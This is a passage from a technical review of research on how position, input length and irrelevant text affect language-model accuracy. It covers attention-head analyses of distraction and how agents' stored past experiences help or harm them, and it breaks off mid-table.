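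Running span rewards recalling the end of the list, which explains the recency result. Free recall rewards every position equally, so something else must cause primacy. To look for that cause, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a list strictly in order, showed primacy, but T5, which has a two-way encoder, did not.

They also tested whether attention sinks contribute. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention weights), they measured the average attention that token k receives from itself and all later tokens:

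$$\alpha(k) = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

Here T is the length of the sequence and A_{i,k} is the attention weight from token i to token k. The researchers looked for layers where this average exceeded 0.8 for the first token, and disrupted attention in those layers. This made free recall worse, most of all for the first item, but barely changed running span. The results of the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U shape. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage.

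These experiments show that a mixture of recall demands can produce the U-shaped curve, but not that ordinary training text contains the same mixture or that this mixture causes the bias in large commercial models. The effect varied even among these small models, since Llama's accuracy was almost flat after the combined memory training.

### Changing the attention directly

If the position bias comes from attention, correcting the attention should reduce it. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models. They first confirmed that documents at the start and end of the input received more attention on average, even after shuffling. They then assumed that the attention to a document is roughly a sum of two parts:

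$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \epsilon$$

Here rel(x) is the relevance of document x, bias(k) is the extra attention position k gets regardless of content, and ε is noise. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and measured the attention it received. Subtracting this from the attention a real document receives in the same position estimates the real document's relevance, up to a constant.

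For example, suppose a dummy gets 5 units of attention in first position and 1 unit in tenth. A real document in first position gets 6, and another in tenth gets 4. The first document gets more attention, but subtracting the dummy's attention at each position leaves 1 unit for the first document and 3 for the one in tenth, so the one in tenth seems more relevant.

With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, raw attention scores ranked the answer document in the top three 21% of the time, compared with 68% for attention scores corrected for position bias. The models' attention therefore contained information about relevance that position bias had obscured.

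Hsieh and colleagues next changed the attention weights during generation to follow the corrected scores. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on attention directly.

However, the method also shifts attention towards the documents that seem most relevant, which could help wherever the answer is in the input. Accuracy improved in 22 of the 24 cases Hsieh and colleagues tested, including most cases with the answer at the start or end. Some of the gain may therefore come from concentrating on relevant documents rather than from removing the position bias. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not show where the bias comes from.

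### Does length alone do harm?

A standard way to test longer inputs is to add more documents. *HELMET*, a benchmark by Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), does this at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens, where K means 1,024. For most of its questions about retrieved passages, it places the answer passage at six evenly spaced positions, so the overall score does not depend on one favourable place. The table shows scores for two of the 59 models on four kinds of task:

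| Task | GPT-4o, 8K | GPT-4o, 128K | Llama-3.1-70B, 8K | Llama-3.1-70B, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted sentence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Answer from retrieved passages | 73.9 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 56.2 |
| Answer with citations | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Rank passages by relevance | 86.9 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 24.5 |

A perfect score for finding one sentence is a poor predictor of how a model will do on harder tasks. But these results don't isolate the effect of length, because the extra passages in the question-answering task are hard negatives, and the ranking task gets harder with more passages to rank.

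Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of input length from the difficulty of finding information. They split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted padding between them. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and question exactly. If a model can recite both but still gets the problem wrong, failure to find the information seems an unlikely cause.

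Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when essays padded the input to 30,000 tokens. Its recitation score was the same on the short versions, but its accuracy on the exam fell by 24.2% with the padding. When it had to add up three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% with about 7,000 tokens of input, while recitation fell by only 8%.

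The recitation test shows that a model can copy the evidence when told to, but not that it used the evidence properly in the run where it tried to solve the problem. Some of these errors could therefore still be retrieval failures.

Du and colleagues also used blank space as padding, in the hope that it would distract less than essays. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that x2 is 100, then claimed that it lacked the value of x2 and could not answer. The table shows how 30,000 whitespace tokens changed the scores of three commercial models, in percentage points:

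| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Exam (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

Most of the changes are modest, and one is an improvement. Claude-3.5's exam score dropped to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that, besides reasoning worse, the model stopped giving answers that the test could score. GPT-4o and Gemini kept perfect scores on the addition task. The published Claude-3.5 figures for that task are identical to its coding figures, probably because of a copying error.

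Padding an input with whitespace may reduce accuracy more than padding it with neutral text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared kinds of padding on MMLU with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Tests that pad inputs with whitespace could therefore overstate the harm of length.

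Du and colleagues ran a stricter test that masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. The relevant tokens kept their original position numbers, as if the padding were still there. Performance still fell, so distance alone seems to do harm.

Liu repeated the masking on a simpler task. The input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must complete the code at the end. With 32K tokens of neutral text visible, Qwen2.5 was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked that text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%, probably because training never exposes a model to such large gaps in position numbers. Masking is therefore a poor way to measure how ordinary length affects accuracy, at least on this task.

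Liu's explanation for the harmless padding starts from the formula for the share of attention that goes to the evidence:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Here s* is the evidence's attention score and the s_j are the scores of everything else. One token that scores close to the evidence can reduce the evidence's share of attention more than a great deal of neutral text. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence scores 10 and each padding token scores 0. A thousand padding tokens leave the evidence with about 96% of the attention. With no padding, one competing token that also scores 10 cuts the evidence's share to 50%, the same effect as about 22,000 padding tokens.

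In Liu's experiments, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when sentences in the same format replaced the neutral text. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Sentences about other nouns lowered accuracy only slightly in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens.

However, nothing in the input marks 4821 as the true code, so a careful human reader could not reliably choose it either. The low scores partly reflect the question's ambiguity and do not show how well a model would ignore a rival code it had reason to reject. The result for neutral text does not have this problem, but it comes from small models on one very simple task.

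The effect of long inputs on reasoning is less clear. Du and colleagues report a similar drop when the evidence sits immediately before the question, so the gap between the two would not be the only cause. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used a comparable layout in their 2026 test, yet the nonsense text barely changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy. The newer model may be better, but the two tests also differed in length, padding and questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang did not vary the position of the evidence or separate it from the question, so their test does not show whether position still matters for models of this generation.

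### Where a lesson sits in an agent's input

The position curves above come from models released in 2024 or earlier and from tasks with one question and one answer. Position might affect an agent's lessons in a similar way, but these curves don't show how large the effect would be for an agent built on a 2026 model.

A lesson in the system prompt sits near the start of the input, where several of these models used information best. But it may come after pages of instructions and tool descriptions, and being near the start may not be enough. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 57.2% when the answer moved from the first position to the fifth.

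A tool result arrives at the end of the input, where recency should help, but its relative position moves toward the start as the input grows. Suppose an agent's input grows by 1,000 tokens per step and a tool returns a lesson at step 5. The lesson is at the end when the agent chooses its next action, in the middle by step 10, and about an eighth of the way through by step 40. It never becomes the first thing in the input, so it may never regain the advantage it had when it arrived.

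By then, some 35,000 tokens separate the lesson from the agent's latest observation. Du and colleagues arranged their evidence, padding and question to imitate this situation in a long chatbot conversation. The results on multi-document questions also suggest that combining an old lesson with a new observation could be harder than using either one alone. Unlike neutral padding, however, an agent's history contains earlier pages, commands and plans from the same task, and some of these may compete with the lesson.

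Putting a retrieved lesson in a prominent position helps only if the lesson is right. Hsieh and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong when the answer was in the middle of the input. In 74% of them, the document that most resembled the model's output was in the half that received more attention. The same bias could draw attention to a mismatched memory at the start of the input, so moving that memory to the middle might make it less harmful.

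There is little direct evidence on how the position of retrieved text or the length of the input affects agents. In one experiment, moving the same memory text between two parts of an agent's input changed the damage it did by at most 0.5 points. That is much smaller than the position effects in the 2023 question-answering tests, but the experiment compared only two positions, so it can't show what happens to a lesson as a long history builds up after it.

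## How does irrelevant text change a model's answer from the inside?

When irrelevant text comes before a question, the model assigns a higher probability to words from that text and often a lower probability to the right answer. Researchers have traced part of each effect to a small share of the attention heads in open-weight models, and switching off some of those heads reduces the distraction. However, the effects on a single answer are usually small, and the experiments use short factual prompts rather than agent tasks.

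### Logits, heads and the residual stream

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in most of these experiments, keeps a vector for each token and updates it through 32 layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their output to the stream:

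$$r_i = m_i + \text{MLP}(m_i), \qquad m_i = r_{i-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{32} h_k(r_{i-1})$$

Here r_i is the stream after layer i, h_1 to h_32 are that layer's heads, and m_i is the stream after the heads have added their output but before the MLP has. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

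$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The model adds the heads' outputs together, so researchers can estimate how much one head contributes to one token's logit. They can also remove a head by setting its output to zero.

Suppose a model gives Berlin a probability of 0.60 as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". The odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. If Berlin's logit falls by 2.3 and all the others stay fixed, the odds fall to 1.5 × e^(−2.3), or about 0.15, and the probability falls to 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13.

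The fall of 2.3 comes from Kukreja and colleagues, who measured how different prefixes changed Berlin's logit. The last column applies each change to the invented starting probability of 0.60:

| Prefix | Change in Berlin's logit | Probability, other logits fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 0.99 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 0.90 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 0.55 |
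| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 0.13 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 0.10 |

On this measure, a remark about computers did almost as much damage as a false answer. But in practice the other logits change too. Across many facts, short irrelevant prefixes lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average, while its lead over the best competing token shrank by only 0.28. The competitor's logit therefore fell by most of the same amount, and a shift that all tokens share leaves the probabilities unchanged. If every competitor moved like the best one, the probability in the example would fall from 0.60 to about 0.53. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short prefixes raised both the right answer's logit and its lead.

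### Words in the input become more likely

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) coined the term "contextual entrainment" for models' tendency to raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the input. They placed a short context before a factual question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The context could be a related fact about bananas, an unrelated fact about Canada's capital or a single random word such as "Promotion". They then compared the probability the model gave to the word from the context with and without that context.

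They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and the word from the context became more likely in all of them. These are the average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, without and with the context:

| Context | Word from the context | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Niu and colleagues report that a word's probability can rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Here, the irrelevant facts raised the word's probability about 30-fold, but only to a quarter of a percent. Entrainment this weak would rarely make the model output the irrelevant word, although it could matter more when several answers have nearly equal probabilities.

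Related facts raised the probability of both the wrong word and the right one. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russia's language made it clear that the answer should be the name of a language, and "Spanish" became the top continuation. False statements about another subject, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece, caused stronger entrainment than true ones.

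Entrainment resembles an older finding called induction. If a model's input contains the sequence A B and later A again, the model tends to output B. It does this even with nonsense. After "Category 40 ids node struction" appears once, a second "Category 40 ids node" makes "struction" the most likely next token. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes how two attention heads together produce this behaviour. Unlike induction, entrainment occurs without a repeated A as a cue.

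### The heads behind entrainment

The responsible heads are hard to identify from attention weights alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers greatly changed attention patterns without changing a model's predictions. Niu and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose removal changed the output. They gave every head a learnable on-off switch and trained the switches to favour the right answer over the word from the context, with a penalty for each head turned off.

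For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Niu and colleagues tested these heads on questions not used in the search. Without any context, the distracting capital ranked about 1,757th among the model's possible next tokens. Adding the context raised it to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th. Switching them off barely changed performance on other tasks. Average accuracy on ten subjects from the MMLU exam, for example, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%.

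However, the right capital ranked first in every condition, even with the context present and all heads working. The experiment therefore shows that these heads promote words from the context, but not that they caused wrong answers on these questions.

Niu and colleagues ran the search separately for each kind of question and found a different set of 30 to 110 heads each time. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. But five repeat searches on the capital-city questions also returned different sets, with any two overlapping by 32% to 55%, so some of the variation comes from the search itself.

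Later work found more overlap between tasks. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for 80 heads on each of 19 kinds of fact, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects, and then on a mixture of them. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 were also in at least one of the separate sets. Removing the mixed set reversed slightly more of the distraction on average than removing the set found for the particular kind of fact, and it did less damage to ordinary fact completion. Removing the heads that the separate searches rarely selected had almost no effect. Zheng and Shi measured this only on prompts where the distractor had already weakened the right answer, so the results don't show how often distractors do harm.

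Memory items usually contain whole sentences, and a model also becomes more likely to repeat these. Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. Putting "Paris is part of France" in the input made that whole sentence a more probable response to "Which country is Tokyo in?" Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads reduced the effect in the models where Liu and Chu searched for heads to switch off.

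*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less affected by false statements in their context but more affected by random words. It compared Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the question raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while a random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Liu and Chu found that entrainment falls with size in newer model families, but they used meaningful statements as context, so their result is compatible with the increase for random words. It is unknown whether that increase continues in today's far larger models.

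### How the right answer loses support

Entrainment lowers the right answer's probability by raising the logits of competing words, but it does not explain why the right answer's own logit falls. Kukreja and colleagues studied this drop in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using five models and irrelevant prefixes of about 12 or 100 tokens. The queries asked for facts or for the person in a particular role, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary.

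Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the irrelevant prefix erased what the model had retrieved about Germany. When a model processes a name, its MLPs add associated information to the residual stream at that position, a process called enrichment. The researchers measured how strongly these additions favoured words associated with the subject over words associated with a different subject, and found that the prefix left this signal effectively unchanged. The MLPs also enriched the irrelevant words, so the stream contained associations for "Computers" as well as "Germany".

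Kukreja and colleagues next examined how the irrelevant words affect the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Some attention heads copy words from the prefix to that position. When the researchers swapped one source word for another and kept the attention weights fixed, these heads' output shifted towards the new word. They then removed the repeated cue that induction needs. The copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their contribution to the copied word, while heads chosen for induction kept at most 4%. Most of the copying thus depended on the cue, but some survived without it, and they call this surviving part parroting.

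Other heads, in the middle layers, pick out answers from the context. They gave about 1% of their attention to an unrelated phrase, compared with 19% to 27% to a correct answer in a matching sentence. Yet irrelevant text still lowered the right answer's logit. In every model except Qwen, replacing the outputs of all the middle-layer heads at the last position with those from a clean run reversed 41% to 90% of this drop. But the same replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a prefix that contained the right answer, so it is too broad to be a useful defence.

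### Intrusion heads

To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues measured how much support for the right answer each head loses, and weighted the loss by the head's attention to the irrelevant prefix. They call the result the intrusion score:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \max(0,\; b_i - c_i)$$

N is the number of test prompts. For prompt i, w_i is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the prefix. The head's direct logit attribution, which measures how far its output points towards the right answer, is b_i without the prefix and c_i with it.

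For example, suppose a head contributes 0.8 to Berlin without the prefix and 0.3 with it, and 30% of its attention goes to the prefix. Its score on that prompt is its attention to the prefix times the drop in its contribution, or 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A head with the same drop but only 2% of its attention on the prefix scores 0.01. A head whose contribution to Berlin rises with the prefix scores zero.

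The score only shows a correlation, so Kukreja and colleagues also intervened on the top 20 heads, replacing their outputs at the last position with those from a clean run. With short prefixes, this restored 18% to 93% of the lost logit in four models, compared with 2% to 5% for 20 random heads. The intervention failed in Qwen, where the short prefixes had raised the logit instead of lowering it.

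The researchers then split each head's output into the part that came from the prefix and the part that came from everything else:

$$o_h = P_h + U_h$$

The prefix part, P_h, promoted words such as "Computers" but hardly affected support for Berlin. The loss of that support came from the other part, U_h, which includes what the head takes from the query. In GPT-2 XL, the heads selected for this test lost 2.95 units of direct support for the right answer, and only 0.04 of that came from the prefix part. In Llama, the heads' total loss was 0.06. The irrelevant text therefore seems to reduce support for the right answer indirectly. The model still has the information about Germany, but these heads contribute less of it to the answer.

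The prefix may change the answer by drawing attention away from the query, but this explanation is incomplete. In Llama, nearly all of the attention that moved to the prefix had previously gone to a marker at the start of the input, one of the attention sinks described earlier.

It's also unclear how much of the loss is due to irrelevance. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant prefix with neutral filler of the same length, the heads still promoted the irrelevant prefix's words, but the difference in support for the right answer was much smaller, so some of the weakening may come from having any text before the query. The loss levelled off at a length of about 50 tokens.

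There is only weak evidence that each step in this "pathway" causes the next, despite the name. An experiment tested whether the copied words at the last position affect what the intrusion heads attend to. Replacing the copying heads' contribution barely changed the intrusion heads' attention or the answer. Intrusion heads seem to read the prefix directly, while the copying happens in parallel.

Intrusion heads also differ from entrainment heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. The two groups have no heads in common, but this is weak evidence on its own because the overlap expected by chance is only 0.7 heads.

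### Masking and replacement

Kukreja and colleagues used these results to build a defence. They chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that are also important for using helpful context. They then masked the attention from the last position to the context in those heads. If a head gives the context a share a_h of its attention, the mask removes P_h and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap:

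$$o_h^{\text{mask}} = \frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

A head that gave the context 20% of its attention would therefore have the rest of its output scaled up by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, if its inputs are unchanged.

The researchers chose the heads once, on factual recall, and applied the mask unchanged to four tasks with added distractors. They measured recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that an intervention restored:

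$$R = 100 \times \frac{E - D}{C - D}$$

C is the accuracy without distractors, D the accuracy with them, and E the accuracy with distractors and the intervention. The table compares the mask with a much broader replacement:

| Task | Ten-head mask | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC, maths problems with irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC, maths problems with an irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
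| HotpotQA, with extra Wikipedia passages | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA, medical questions with extra abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

The paper's appendix gives only 45.3% for the mask on PubMedQA, based on the cases where all the interventions have results. Using this figure would lower the average to about 52%.

The mask's effect was also uneven. With eight extra passages on HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four extra passages, accuracy was 44% with or without the mask. On PubMedQA with two extra abstracts, Mistral lost 28 points and Qwen lost 26, and the mask recovered none of the lost accuracy.

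It is surprising that the mask helped this much on longer tasks, because it did almost nothing on the recall prompts used to choose the heads. In Llama, both short and long irrelevant prefixes lowered the right answer's logit by more than 1, and masking ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. The benefit on longer tasks may therefore come from something other than reversing the effect found on the recall prompts. For example, the mask might make the model rely less on plausible but unhelpful passages, which the recall prompts did not contain.

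The oracle replacement instead swaps the whole residual vector at the last position for the one from a clean run, at each step of generation. This cannot be deployed, because it requires knowing which text is irrelevant and running the model without it, and the answer from that clean run could then be used directly. In Llama, the swap happens at layer 30 of 32, when most of the computation is finished, so a recovery near 100% is not very surprising. The recovery shows that the damage is present in that vector, but it is little evidence of where the damage began.

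The ten-head mask doesn't need a clean run, but it needs access to the model's internals and a list of positions that count as context. It doesn't distinguish relevant context from irrelevant context. When the input contained both an irrelevant passage and one with the answer, as an agent's input usually does, masking the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

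### From recall prompts to agents

Most of these circuit experiments test open-weight base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on prompts that end just before a one-word answer. Kukreja and colleagues, however, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The two versions had similar intrusion scores but shared only six of the ten heads chosen for masking. In the tuned version, the mask slightly raised the right answer's logit with short prefixes and slightly lowered it with long ones.

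If entrainment works the same way in agents, a memory that names a button would make the agent a little more likely to click it. A memory of a similar task could have a stronger effect, because repeated wording triggers induction. In the tin example, a record that begins "Heat the tin" shares much more wording with the instruction to cool the tin than the record about moving a mug does. This would fit the finding that hard negatives reduce accuracy more than random text does.

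But this is an inference, because none of these experiments measured an agent's choice of action. An action can take many tokens and may follow several paragraphs of reasoning. A small change in one token's probability could have no effect on the action, or it could lead the agent to a different page.

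## Do past experiences that do not fit the task make agents worse?

Agents tend to repeat the actions in a retrieved record, so a bad record can lead them to a wrong action. In experiments, the clearest damage comes from records that were already wrong when the agent stored them. There is less evidence about records that were right for an old task but don't fit the new one. In coding tests, lessons from other kinds of tasks raised average success slightly.

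### Copying from similar tasks

Xiong and colleagues studied experience-following in the hospital, driving and network agents mentioned earlier. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, but the driving agent showed similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

For each task, the researchers measured how closely the task matched the retrieved one, and how closely the agent's output matched the retrieved output:

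| Agent | Match between tasks | Match between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Cosine similarity of the two questions | A score from a tool that detects plagiarised code |
| Driving | Distance between vectors for the car's state, goal and recent path | Distance between planned paths |
| Network | Average relative difference between traffic features | Similarity of the written answers' embeddings |

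For the driving agent, the output measure is

$$s = e^{-\gamma \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2}$$

where v_1 and v_2 are the two paths as lists of coordinates and γ is 1. Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 1 score 0.37, and paths at a distance of 2 score 0.02. The paper's appendix describes v_2 as the correct path and not the retrieved one, which would make this a measure of accuracy. That may be a slip, because the hospital measure does compare new code with retrieved code.

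In all three agents, the more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs tended to be. This alone doesn't show that the agents copied anything. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory and solved every task correctly would produce the same pattern. Some of the plots also use running averages, which change smoothly and can appear correlated even when the results for individual tasks aren't.

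Better evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial store and then made no further changes to it. Performance dropped quickly, within the 500 tasks of the test. The tasks and their correct answers were the same as before, so the content of the records must have affected what the agent did.

### What goes into the store

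If agents copy their records, it matters which records they keep. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies, all starting from the same store of correct examples. The first is a fixed memory, which never changes. The second adds everything the agent does, the third adds only what a coarse evaluator accepts, and the fourth adds only what a strict evaluator accepts. The coarse evaluator is a language model's judgment, which for the hospital agent is the agent's own signal that it has finished. The strict evaluator checks each result against the known right answer, as a stand-in for careful human review.

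| Policy | Hospital | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Coarse selection | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Both agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, by about 4 points for the hospital agent and 8 for the driving agent. Strict selection worked best for both and more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy. Every run had some memory, so this comparison can't show whether storing everything is worse than having no memory.

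With coarse selection, the hospital agent was almost twice as accurate as it was with 100 correct examples, even though more than half of the records it added were probably wrong. Under strict selection, it added about 900 records at an accuracy of 38.9%, which implies roughly 2,300 tasks. Under coarse selection, it solved about 735 of those tasks but stored nearly 1,800 new records. Some of the bad records probably did more good than harm, because a bigger store offers closer matches and code that returns a wrong answer may still name the right tables.

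The paper appeared at ACL 2026 with revised tables. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group, gives nearly the same figures for these two agents. For the network agent, the slides list 71.5% with fixed memory, 59.9% when it stores everything and 85.4% with strict selection. Strict selection scored only 63.3% in the paper's earlier version, so that test evidently changed.

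The revised version also compares coarse evaluators of different quality. According to Ida, the driving agent succeeded 36.9% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and 40.0% with GPT-4.1-mini. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 300 labelled examples raised this to 47.4%, close to the 51.0% for strict selection. So an agent can benefit from its own experience without a perfect evaluator, but an untrained one may not be good enough.

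### How errors spread

Storing every past experience harms agents partly because errors propagate. The agent retrieves a wrong record, copies the mistake and stores the result, which it may retrieve in a later task.

A small invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task and succeeds 80% of the time when the record is right, but only 30% of the time when it is wrong. It works in batches and draws its records from the previous batch. If p_n is the share of right records in batch n, then

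$$p_{n+1} = 0.8\,p_n + 0.3\,(1 - p_n)$$

If the store starts with no errors, the next batches are 80%, 70% and 65% right, and the share that is right approaches 60%. An agent that stored only its successes would stay at 80%. In this example, errors lead to more errors, but the error rate levels off because the agent sometimes succeeds despite a bad record.

To measure the effect in the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues created an error-free version of each policy. It retrieved the same past situations, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had planned. The error-free versions did better from the start. The gap kept growing when the agent stored everything or used coarse selection, as expected if errors propagate.

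Under strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own past paths than with the correct ones. Ida suggests that these reference paths, which come from human drivers, may not be the best possible. But the test scored the agent by its distance from those same paths, so this can't be the whole explanation. The agent's own paths may be easier for it to reuse.

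### Deleting records by their past usefulness

An agent can also judge a record later, by what happens when it uses the record. Xiong and colleagues call this history-based deletion. If the agent has retrieved record i on f_i tasks, and task m received the score Φ_m, the record's average usefulness is

$$U_i = \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i} \Phi_m$$

The system deletes a record once it has been retrieved enough times and its U_i is at or below a threshold. For the hospital agent, the minimum was about five retrievals, and the threshold with the strict evaluator was 0.7. The system would therefore delete a record that the agent had used on ten tasks and succeeded on six. This is a demanding standard for an agent that solves about 40% of its tasks.

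A simpler method, periodic deletion, removes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. Combined deletion removes records that fail either test. The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets:

| Evaluator | Deletion | Hospital | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
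| Strict | Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict | History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Coarse | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Coarse | History-based | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse | Combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

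With the strict evaluator, history-based deletion raised success by about 4 points for two agents and 1 point for the third. Periodic deletion removed most of the stored records with little loss in performance, so many of them were probably redundant. With the coarse evaluator, history-based deletion lowered success by more than 7 points for the network agent and 3 points for the driving agent. An evaluator that accepts bad records can also rate good ones as bad, which causes them to be deleted.

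Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored memory. The labels are free when the environment shows whether a task succeeded, as a software test does. In the strict runs, however, the labels came from known correct answers, which an agent in real use usually doesn't have.

### Correct records that do not help

Deleting some records helped even under strict selection, which admits only records whose results were right or close to it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call misaligned experience replay, where a record from a seemingly successful task is a poor guide to the current one. Unlike error propagation, this can happen even when the record contains no mistake.

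For each task, the researchers found the retrieved record that most resembled the agent's output. They then compared tasks where history-based deletion eventually removed that record with tasks where the record remained. Deleted records matched their tasks about as closely as surviving records did, but the agent's outputs resembled them much less. The researchers conclude that the deleted records gave little guidance and left the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

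This pattern doesn't show that the records caused failures. The system deletes records because tasks that used them went badly, but some groups of tasks are hard with or without the records. Suppose ten similar hospital questions are all beyond the agent, and it retrieves the same correct record for each. It fails most of them, writing wrong code that looks unlike the right code in the record. Because the questions closely match the record's task but the agent's code doesn't match the record's code, the system deletes the record, even if the agent would have failed every question without it.

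Low output similarity also means that the agent didn't follow the record. If the record did harm, it did so by displacing a better example or confusing the agent, not by leading it to copy the wrong steps. The measure would miss the tin example, because an agent that followed the melting procedure when it had to solidify the tin would fail with an output very similar to the record.

The gains from deletion are better evidence, because they come from changing the store and measuring the effect. They suggest that some correct records are worse than whatever the agent retrieves in their place. Still, deletion changes the whole store, so the gains don't show that misaligned records are the cause. Ida reports that the published version demonstrates misaligned replay on a fourth, synthetic agent that predicts the output of a hidden linear function. For that agent, history-based deletion lowered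 success from 71.0% to 69.8%.

A direct test would be to run the same tasks with and without the suspect records, as Lee and colleagues do to measure Gain and Regression.

### Lessons from other kinds of coding task

The three agents above always retrieved records from their own kind of work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a bigger mismatch by giving coding agents memories from other kinds of coding. They used six benchmarks, ranging from competitive programming to replicating astrophysics papers. For each benchmark, the store held only memories from the other benchmarks, and the agent received the three most similar to its task or to its plan for the task.

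The memories came in four forms: raw trajectories, workflows, summaries and short general lessons, which the paper calls insights. These are the results for GPT-5-mini with the most and least detailed forms. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
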